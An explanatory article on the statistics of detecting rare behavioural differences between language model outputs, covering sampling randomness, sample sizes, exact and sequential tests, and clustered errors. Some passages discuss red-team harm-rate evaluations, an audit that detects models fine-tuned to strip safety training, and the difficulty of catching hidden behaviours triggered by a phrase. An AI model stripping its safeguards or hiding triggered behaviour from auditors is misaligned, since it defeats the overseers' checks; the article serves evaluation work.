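# Finding rare differences between language model outputs: sample sizes and the limits of context and memory

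## Random variation and real differences in generated text

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and at most steps chance plays a part in which piece comes next. The same model, given the same request twice, therefore usually produces two different texts. This makes it hard to see the effect of replacing a model with a newer version, or of rewording the instructions that go in with every request. Nearly every new text would differ from every old one even if the change had no effect. A few may also differ because of the change, and those are the differences a comparison is meant to find.

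Doctors running a drug trial separate the drug's effect from the ordinary variation in illness by treating enough patients and counting recoveries. The same arithmetic works for texts, but the doctors decide beforehand what to count. A change to a model can alter the tone, length or accuracy of its texts, or the names of the characters in its stories, and often nobody has thought to check the feature that changed.

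### How chance enters a text

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting the person running the model can often choose. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service model has read "refund order please" and has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

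| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. With a second setting, *top-p*, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. At temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, the first two tokens in the table add up to only 83.9%, so the software keeps the third and discards "deny request".

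The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, without a cut-off, two separate runs would draw different tokens at this step 53% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 they would do so 24% of the time. The model computes its next scores from the text with the drawn token added, so one early difference changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Once two runs differ, they rarely converge again, because so many continuations are possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of just twenty tokens.

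A *prompt* is the text given to a model, and an *output* is one text the model generates in reply. *Decoding variation* means the differences between outputs that arise because the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

One way to remove the randomness is to set the temperature to zero. The formula breaks down at that value, so most software instead picks the most probable token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*. Without a random draw, the same prompt should give the same text.

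A language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

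Rounding can cause the same prompt to produce different texts. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order of its additions partly by the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a change in the last digits is enough to swap the order of two tokens whose scores are nearly tied, and the texts differ from that token on. Changing the batch does not always change the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt run under five batch arrangements. Four gave the same text, and the fifth, a batch of eight identical prompts, gave a text that differed from token 58 on. This shows that the effect occurs, but one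 prompt is not enough to estimate how often.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 902 school mathematics problems, in 6,596 wordings, twice on each of three models, using greedy decoding and identical settings. They tested one of the models in two modes. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about equally in both directions, so accuracy did not shift systematically. In smaller repeat samples, the share that changed ranged from 0.2% to 4.9%, though a cap on answer length may have inflated some of those figures.

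Two runs of the same model at temperature zero might differ on 2% of answers, so a developer who finds that many changes between an old model and a new one doesn't yet have evidence of a real difference. Many more changes in one direction than the other would be evidence.

This remaining variation can be eliminated, but doing so slows generation. When He replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of his two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. That mode also accepts a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so runs above temperature zero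 are repeatable too.

These options exist for people who run a model on their own machines. Customers of a commercial provider cannot choose them, and some can no longer request greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards reject any non-default temperature or top-p, and that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones.

To learn how often a model does something, one has to draw many outputs and count, even if its outputs can be made perfectly repeatable. Greedy decoding yields only one text per prompt. If a model does something odd in 8% of the texts it writes at ordinary settings, the greedy text either has the oddity or lacks it, and doesn't show how often it occurs at those settings. Rounding also adds a little noise at ordinary settings. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces shifts in the token probabilities themselves,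 mostly in those between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Forty-one outputs in five hundred

Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, did this with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta. They asked it whether it thought the statement that a person's gender is frozen in time was true or false. The prompt also contained a *persona*, a short description of the character the model should answer as. One persona, "agreeable", was compassionate, cooperative and trusting. Another, "conservative", was inclined to value tradition and wary of change. The researchers generated 500 outputs with each.

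The model answered on behalf of the reader in 41 of the 500 "agreeable" outputs and in none of the 500 "conservative" outputs. It used phrases such as "you believe that a person's gender" when it should have given the persona's own view.

A *group* is the set of outputs from one source, where a source is a model, a version of a model or a prompt. This example has two groups of 500. A *behaviour* is a property that an output either has or lacks, in this case answering for the reader. The *rate* is the share of outputs from a source that show the behaviour, and the observed rates are 8.2% and zero. The 41 outputs counted are those that contain the three tokens "You", "you" and "believe", which a program picked out by comparing word counts. The count would have missed any output that answered for the reader in other words, so 8.2% only approximates the rate of the behaviour.

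An observed rate is only an estimate of the true rate, which is the share of outputs that would show the behaviour if the model kept generating forever. A behaviour that never appears in 500 outputs may still have a true rate above zero, since one with a true rate of 0.5% would be absent from 500 outputs about 8% of the time. A *systematic difference* is a difference between the true rates of two sources, and it would remain however many outputs one drew. Decoding variation makes observed rates differ from true ones, so the task is to decide whether a gap between two observed rates is larger than this variation is likely to produce alone.

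To decide this, statisticians first assume that the persona made no difference. The 41 outputs could then have landed in either group, as if someone had shuffled all 1,000 outputs and dealt them into two piles of 500. All 41 would land in the same pile about four times in ten trillion. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates were equal. People often misread it as the probability that there is no difference, but the calculation already assumes there is none.

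The *significance level* is a threshold, usually 5%, that a researcher sets in advance. A p-value below it counts as a detection. When no difference exists, a test at the 5% level will produce a false detection up to 5% of the time.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference. It depends on the size of the difference and the number of outputs. With 500 outputs per group, the test would almost always detect a difference like the one between the two personas. With ten per group, and no instances in the "conservative" group, the p-value drops below 5% only if the "agreeable" group has at least five instances. At a true rate of 8.2%, ten outputs contain five or more instances about once in 1,500 times, so the power is roughly 0.07%.

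### What a reader of ten outputs sees

Few people generate 500 outputs to try out a new prompt; most read a handful. If the true rate of a behaviour is 8.2%, the probability that ten outputs all lack it is 0.918<sup>10</sup>, or 42.5%. There is another 38% chance that exactly one output shows the behaviour, which looks like a slip.

More common differences are easier to find in a small sample. The words "traditional" and "roles" both appeared in 181 of the "conservative" outputs and in only 7 of the "agreeable" ones. At that rate, ten "conservative" outputs would all lack them only about 1% of the time.

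People who read only a few outputs can miss differences that are plainly on the page and report others that aren't real. Hedderich and colleagues showed 50 online participants two groups of ten short texts and asked how the groups differed. Fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors in the two groups differed in gender. In a pair of groups about farming, only a quarter noticed that the crops differed, and 54% reported other differences, although the crops were the only systematic one. The texts were at most 30 words long and most participants were not specialists, so an expert might do better, but an expert would normally have to read much longer texts.

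In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) treat a single response as one random draw, so they require any tool for comparing models to work on samples of responses. They drew 50 responses per persona for their own comparison of personas. A behaviour that occurs in 8.2% of responses would appear about four times on average in a sample of that size, and would be absent from only 1.4% of such samples.

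### Confirming a difference and finding one

A *named difference* is one that somebody stated before looking at the test data, such as "this persona makes the model answer for the reader". Confirming one is fairly mechanical. A researcher draws new outputs from each source, labels each for that behaviour, counts the labels and runs a statistical test. The main decision is how many outputs to draw, and standard formulas give the number.

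Nobody had named this pattern in advance. Hedderich and colleagues call it the most surprising one in that experiment, and their program found it only because it compared the two groups for every combination of words that set them apart. Finding an *unnamed difference* is a separate and harder task than checking for one already named. An automatic score doesn't help, because it measures only what its designer chose. A person or program has to go through enough outputs to include the rare ones, and recognise a pattern in them. People tire of this, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

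Searching for differences also makes the p-value unreliable. A program that tries thousands of word combinations will find some that look lopsided by chance, so a difference found this way normally needs a second test on fresh outputs. The split in the 41 outputs is so uneven that it would be very unlikely to arise by chance even among a billion candidate patterns, but weaker differences still need the second test.

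Developers who move from one model release to the next face both jobs. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers by default than earlier Opus models and that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor. A developer can check these named changes one by one, but providers are unlikely to announce some other changes. When Hedderich and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, the share of stories about a Dr. Li that featured oatmeal for breakfast rose from none to 61%. Overall scores can also hide changes. Faghih and colleagues found that turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 models lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 3 points on average, while 25% of the questions became easier for the models to get right and 32% became harder. Some of these shifts will be noise, since 5.5% to 11.6% of questions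 shifted in the mathematics reruns with no change to the model.

An auditor, someone who checks a model for unfair or unsafe conduct, more often begins with a specific difference to test for, such as whether the model assumes that a doctor is a man. In the Llama 2 stories, the doctor was male in 132 of 500 when the prompt gave no name, and in 499 of 500 when it gave the name Smith. An auditor who tests only for differences listed in advance will miss unlisted behaviours, such as answering for the reader.

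People who edit prompts are perhaps the most likely to miss a real difference, because many of their edits look harmless. Hedderich and colleagues put 500 opinion questions to the model with line breaks between the parts of the prompt, and it rejected 296 of the statements. When they used double bars instead, it rejected 462. Someone who changed only the punctuation would have had no particular difference in mind to test for.

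## How many outputs it takes to confirm a named difference

A researcher testing for a particular difference must first decide how many outputs to draw. A test with too few will probably miss a real difference, but drawing more than necessary wastes money and computing time. The right number depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is and whether the other group also shows it.

The calculations below use the conventional significance level of 5% and power of 80%. They assume that the outputs are independent and correctly labeled, and a test requires more outputs when either assumption fails. A researcher who tests several named differences at once also needs a stricter significance level for each.

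### What a count of zero shows

If a behaviour has a true rate of $p$, a single output lacks it with probability $1-p$. The probability that $n$ independent outputs all lack it is therefore

$$(1-p)^n$$

At the 8.2% rate of the "agreeable" persona, 36 outputs bring the probability of seeing no example of the difference below 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 outputs for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur also applied the formula to published safety tests such as AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a true rate of 1% harmful answers would have a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520 requests, and a model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

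The formula also works in reverse. Someone who has seen no instances in $n$ outputs can work out how high the true rate might still be, by setting the probability to 5% and solving for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above $3/n$, at least 95% of samples of $n$ outputs would contain an instance, so a researcher who finds none can put the rate below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. None of the 500 "conservative" outputs answered for the reader, so the 95% upper bound on the rate under that persona is about 0.6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications (*Probability of adverse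 events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the bound to about $3.7/n$, or 0.74% when there are no occurrences in 500 outputs, so published sample sizes for the same task can disagree. *KinyaMed* (2026) uses the two-sided interval to calculate how many cases it takes to show that a classifier labels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. It gets 368 if no errors occur, compared with Kaur's 299.

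However, a plan that allows no errors can fail a classifier that meets the limit. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.2%, well within the 1% limit, would make at least one error in 368 cases about 52% of the time. *KinyaMed* therefore specifies 720 cases at that true rate, enough for the classifier to pass with up to two errors. If the true rate is 0.5%, the number rises to 2,470.

When the true rate is far below $1/n$, the observed rate is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that random samples then cannot distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>. Researchers can easily mistake such zeros for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random at set rates, the lowest of which were 0.1%, 0.05%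 and 0.01%. At those three rates, none of the 90 batches of 50 trials contained a failure, and the formula predicts about 88 empty batches. In a pooled graph, this looks like an effect that vanishes at low rates, but the models had no failures to respond to.

### When one group lacks the behaviour

Seeing a behaviour once in one group and never in the other doesn't confirm a difference, because a single instance would appear in only one group even if both were equally likely to produce it. The standard test for small counts is *Fisher's exact test*, the shuffling-and-dealing calculation that gave the p-value for the two personas.

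Suppose there are $k$ instances, all in one of two large groups of equal size. Under random dealing each instance is equally likely to land in either group, so all $k$ land in the first group with probability $2^{-k}$, and all $k$ land in the second with the same probability. The two-sided p-value is therefore about

$$2 \times 2^{-k}$$

Five instances in one group and none in the other give 6.25%, and six give 3.1%. A researcher therefore needs at least six to reach the 5% level, whether each group contains a hundred outputs or a hundred thousand. The approximation is slightly too high for groups of 24 or fewer, where five instances are enough, as in the earlier example with ten outputs per group.

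A researcher who draws just enough outputs to expect six instances will get fewer than six about 45% of the time. To get six or more in 80% of experiments, the expected number has to be about 7.9. This figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare independent events vary. Dividing it by the rate gives the number of outputs per group:

- about 96 at a rate of 8.2%
- about 790 at 1%
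- about 7,900 at 0.1%

For 90% power the expected count rises to about 9.3, which means 113 outputs per group at 8.2%.

So Hedderich and colleagues generated 500 outputs per persona, about five times as many as they needed to confirm this one difference. With 500 outputs per group, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting any behaviour that occurs in 1.6% or more of one group's outputs and in none of the other's.

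A named difference often has a direction, such as "this persona makes the model answer for the reader *more* often". If the researcher commits to that direction in advance, the p-value is $2^{-k}$, so five instances suffice, and 82 outputs per group give 80% power at a rate of 8.2%. But the researcher must then ignore a difference in the opposite direction, however large. This doesn't suit a developer who wants to know about any change, so the figures in the rest of this section are two-sided unless marked otherwise.

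A few instances in the other group raise the requirement noticeably. In large equal groups, the 5% level requires the following counts:

| Instances in the group with fewer | Instances needed in the other group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |

### When both groups show the behaviour

Many changes make a behaviour more or less common without adding or removing it entirely. The number of outputs showing the behaviour then varies by chance for both models, so the test has to detect a difference between two uncertain counts.

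If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate in a group of $n$ outputs typically misses it by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The gap between two observed rates has a typical error, called its *standard error*, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

When the counts are large, the observed gap follows a bell-shaped normal distribution around the true one. A two-sided test at the 5% level then counts a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as a detection. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting $p_1 - p_2$ equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives the number of outputs per group:

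$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 50% and 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the bottom is 0.01, so $n$ is 7.85 × 49, or about 385. The same calculation for other pairs of rates gives these results:

| True rates | Outputs per group | Instances expected in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 193 and 231 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 780 and 860 |
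| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 19,600 and 20,000 |
| 4.1% and 8.2% | 535 | 22 and 44 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

The top three rows keep the baseline at 50% and shrink the gap, $\delta$. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies the number by about a hundred. Chance variation shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. With a fixed baseline, the number needed therefore grows as $1/\delta^2$.

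In the bottom three rows, the behaviour gets rarer while the ratio stays at two to one. If the lower rate is $p$ and the higher is $2p$, the numerator is close to $3p$ and the denominator is $p^2$, so $n$ is about $23.5/p$. The requirement grows only as $1/p$ because the chance variation also shrinks as the behaviour gets rarer. The number of instances stays fixed at roughly 23 in one group and 47 in the other, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes ten times as many outputs. The same pattern holds for a behaviour that one group lacks, with 7.9 expected instances however rare it is.

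Confirming a difference between 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 61 times as many outputs as confirming one between 50% and 60%. The gap is a hundred times smaller, so it would take 10,000 times as many if only the size of the gap mattered.

Confirming that a behaviour has halved takes many more outputs than confirming that it has gone. A developer who edits the "agreeable" prompt to stop the model answering for the reader needs about 96 outputs per version to confirm a complete fix, and about 535 to confirm a fix that works half the time. For safety tests, Kaur reports that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but showing that a new model has halved that rate to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. In Kaur's simulations, a test the size of AdvBench detected that improvement in 23% of runs, and one the size of the largest of eight published sets, with 2,100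 prompts, detected it in 59%. Both figures are for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would detect the improvement less often.

These numbers depend on rates that nobody knows before the experiment, and planners tend to be optimistic. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials, 18 of which had used power calculations to set their size. Eight had assumed that one treatment would double the median survival or disease-free time, which let them plan for only 30 to 50 patients per treatment. It is safer to choose the smallest difference that would change a decision and draw enough outputs to detect it.

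### Error bars for small counts

A result should come with an interval of plausible true rates as well as a p-value. The textbook 95% interval takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This way of calculating the interval fails when few outputs show the behaviour, because it estimates the chance variation from the observed rate. If no outputs show it, the estimated variation is zero and the interval has no width, as though the researcher had proved that the behaviour never occurs. If one output in 500 shows it, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

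The *Wilson interval* avoids this by using each candidate rate to calculate its own chance variation. It contains every $p$ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Instances in 500 outputs | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.76% |
| 1 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.04% to 1.12% |
| 41 | 5.8% to 10.6% | 6.1% to 10.9% |

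The two methods give nearly the same result at 41 instances. Someone planning to repeat the persona experiment could also use the lower end of the Wilson interval, 6.1%, as a cautious guess at the true rate, and would then draw about 130 outputs per group instead of 96.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation. They simulated test results from known true rates, with between 3 and 100 questions per test. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the observed data, were also too narrow.

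The paper's title recommends caution below "a few hundred datapoints", but that threshold is too low for rare behaviours. The simulation drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so most were far from rare. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 100 outputs contains no instances 37% of the time, and each of those samples gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The same happens with 1,000 outputs at a rate of 0.1%, so the number of instances is a better guide to whether the interval is reliable than the number of outputs.

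Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method first treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $s$ instances in $n$ outputs, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. With no instances in 500 outputs, the interval runs from 0.005% to 0.73%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which *KinyaMed* uses, is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

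When comparing two groups, the result can depend on the test. With four instances in one group and none in the other, the normal approximation gives a difference of 2.0 standard errors and a p-value of 4.6%, which looks significant, but Fisher's test gives 12.5%. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious, especially for small samples. They suggest drawing 2,000 plausible rates from each group's Beta distribution, subtracting one set from the other, and checking whether the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero. For large groups, five instances against none pass this check but fail Fisher's test.

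That one instance saves about 14 outputs per group at a rate of 8.2%, and nearly 1,200 at 0.1%. This makes the Bayesian method attractive when outputs are expensive. Fisher's test is easier to defend when someone is likely to dispute the result, because it limits false detections to 5% whatever the true rates are.

### Checking the results before the end

Repeating the test as outputs arrive and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false detections. Even if there is no real difference, the observed gap fluctuates as outputs accumulate, and each additional test raises the probability of finding it above the threshold at least once.

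Pocock calculated the effect for medical trials. Of the 40 investigators he surveyed, 33 had analysed their results before their trials ended. He assumed equally spaced tests and normally distributed measurements, and reported that other kinds of data behave similarly.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false detection, testing at 5% each time | Level per test that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
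| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

After 1,000 tests on a growing sample, the chance of at least one false detection is 53%, and a researcher who never stops testing is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually, even if none exists. Ten separate experiments would produce at least one false detection 40% of the time. Ten tests on one growing sample do so less often because each test reuses most of the data from the one before.

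One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and use the stricter significance level in the last column. If one group never shows the behaviour, the other must show it seven times in a five-test plan and eight times in a ten-test plan, instead of six times for a single test. At a rate of 8.2%, the five-test plan needs about 111 outputs per group for 80% power, compared with 96 for a single test, but the experiment will often end sooner. Pocock applied the five-test plan to a lymphoma trial and called the result "interesting but inconclusive" because the final p-value was below 5% but above the plan's threshold of 1.58%.

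Another kind of test treats the experiment as a series of bets and lets the researcher check after every output, without planning the number of checks in advance. Suppose a researcher starts with a stake of 1 and generates outputs in pairs, one from each persona. In most pairs neither output answers for the reader, and the stake doesn't change. When exactly one output does, it is equally likely to come from either persona if the true rates are equal. The researcher bets 80% of the current stake, at even odds, that it will come from the "agreeable" persona. A win multiplies the stake by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. The researcher reports a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20.

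If the two rates are equal, these bets are fair, and the expected value of the stake stays at 1 however long the betting continues. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 to 5%. Because this limit covers the whole experiment, the researcher can check the stake after every pair and stop at any time. For a different significance level $\alpha$, the target is $1/\alpha$ instead of 20.

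In this example, six instances in the "agreeable" group and none in the other bring the stake to 34, so the betting test succeeds at the sixth instance. Getting six instances takes 73 pairs on average at a rate of 8.2%. A one-sided fixed test in the same direction needs only five instances, but the researcher has to choose 82 outputs per group in advance to have an 80% chance of getting them. If the true rate were 20%, the betting test would stop after about 30 pairs, so it is especially useful when the researcher has little idea of the rate.

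*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) develops a more flexible test of this kind for two groups of yes-or-no outcomes. In simulations with repeated checking, Fisher's test produced far too many false detections, while the new test stayed within its limit. Because the new test could often stop early, its power was similar to that of Fisher's test used properly. Researchers can also multiply the final stakes from separate experiments and keep the same guarantee, so they can add more outputs after an inconclusive result. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the method to confidence intervals for the difference or ratio between two rates, which stay valid whenever the researcher stops.

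*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to detect changes between model versions. The test sends each prompt to both versions, and a separate program scores each output between 0 and 1 for a chosen property such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier outputs which scores distinguish the two versions, then chooses the bets. An auditor can also set a tolerance, so that the stake tends to grow only if the difference exceeds it.

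To test the method, they trained three models further to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples per test, they detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, they found a difference in fewer than 5% of tests. In a separate experiment, they compared translations from two models whose average quality scores were 0.17 and 0.30, and 100 samples were enough to detect the difference in nearly all runs.

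These were broad changes that affected many outputs, and Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for highly isolated ones, such as a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. Any betting test of this design needs many outputs to detect a rare behaviour. Each pair multiplies the stake by less than 2, so for a yes-or-no behaviour the stake cannot reach 20 until at least five pairs have differed. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of one version's outputs and in none of the other's, getting five such pairs takes an average of 5,000 outputs from each version.

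## Why a thousand outputs can count for far fewer

The sample sizes in the previous section hold for independent, correctly labelled outputs, which researchers seldom have. They often send each prompt several times, and outputs from the same prompt resemble each other. Many behaviours appear only on certain prompts, and a sample may contain few or none of those prompts. Because few researchers read thousands of outputs themselves, most leave the labelling to a *judge*, a language model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour, and judges make mistakes.

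### Repeats of the same prompt

Suppose a researcher sends 100 prompts to a model ten times each. Some prompts produce the behaviour often and others hardly ever, so the first few outputs from a prompt are a good guide to the rest. The 1,000 outputs therefore give a less precise estimate of the model's overall rate than one output from each of 1,000 prompts would.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$. For a yes-or-no behaviour, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

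$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the rate on prompt $i$ and $p$ is the average rate. If all prompts have the same rate, $\rho$ is 0. If each prompt produces the behaviour either always or never, $\rho$ is 1. With $m$ outputs per prompt, the variance of the observed rate is larger than for independent outputs by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With ten outputs per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 outputs carry as much information as about 182 independent ones. Drawing 100 outputs per prompt instead of ten would raise the effective sample size only to about 198. However many outputs the researcher draws per prompt, it cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by $\rho$, which here is $100/0.5 = 200$.

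Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, measured the correlation between answers to the same prompt on whether a model names a particular person when asked for, say, the best estate agent in Warsaw. Four models each answered 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers. The correlation was 0.258, so these answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. Prompts written from a common template can resemble each other in the same way. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

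How much repeated outputs count depends on what is being studied. In the Llama 2 experiment, all 500 outputs per persona answered the same question about gender. All 500 count as evidence about that question, but together they count as only one prompt when judging how the persona affects answers in general. More repeats would not show whether the model also answers for the reader about taxes.

Published figures sometimes leave the unit unclear. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Kaur notes that this gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

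### Clustered standard errors and pairing

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method from the social sciences that corrects the error bars without a separate estimate of $\rho$. To calculate the *clustered standard error*, the researcher first works out how far each output's score (1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not) lies above or below the average score. Adding up these distances for each prompt gives a total, $D_c$ for prompt $c$, and with $n$ outputs in all the error is

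$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

If the outputs from one prompt are unrelated, their distances from the average partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if they tend to fall on the same side of the average, the distances add up and the error grows. When every prompt has the same number of repeats, averaging each prompt's outputs and then calculating an ordinary standard error from the 100 averages gives nearly the same result.

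The correction for clustering can vary widely between tests, so researchers have to measure it rather than assume a typical value. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

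Because outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, a second test on new outputs can also be unreliable if it reuses the prompts from the first. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) avoid this by splitting their data by prompt, so that all outputs from one prompt are used either to suggest a difference or to test it.

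The design effect applies to a single rate, or to two groups that answer different prompts. If both groups answer the same prompts, a prompt that brings the behaviour out in both adds to both rates, and the effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Miller therefore recommends *pairing*: take the difference between the two groups on each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those differences. With $N$ prompts and $m$ repeats per group, the variance of the average difference is

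$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average decoding variation within a prompt for each source. The benefit depends on how well the two sources agree about which prompts bring the behaviour out. For 100 prompts, ten repeats and $\rho = 0.5$ in both groups, with similar average rates, the formula gives:

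| Correlation between the two sources' rates across prompts | Independent outputs that 1,000 are worth, per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |

In the bottom row, the outputs count for more than their number because pairing removes variation that two separate sets of 1,000 prompts would have added. Two versions of one model might come close to this for a common behaviour. But if one source never shows the behaviour, as when people look for rare new behaviours, its rate is zero on every prompt. Pairing then removes no variation, and the full design effect applies to the other source.

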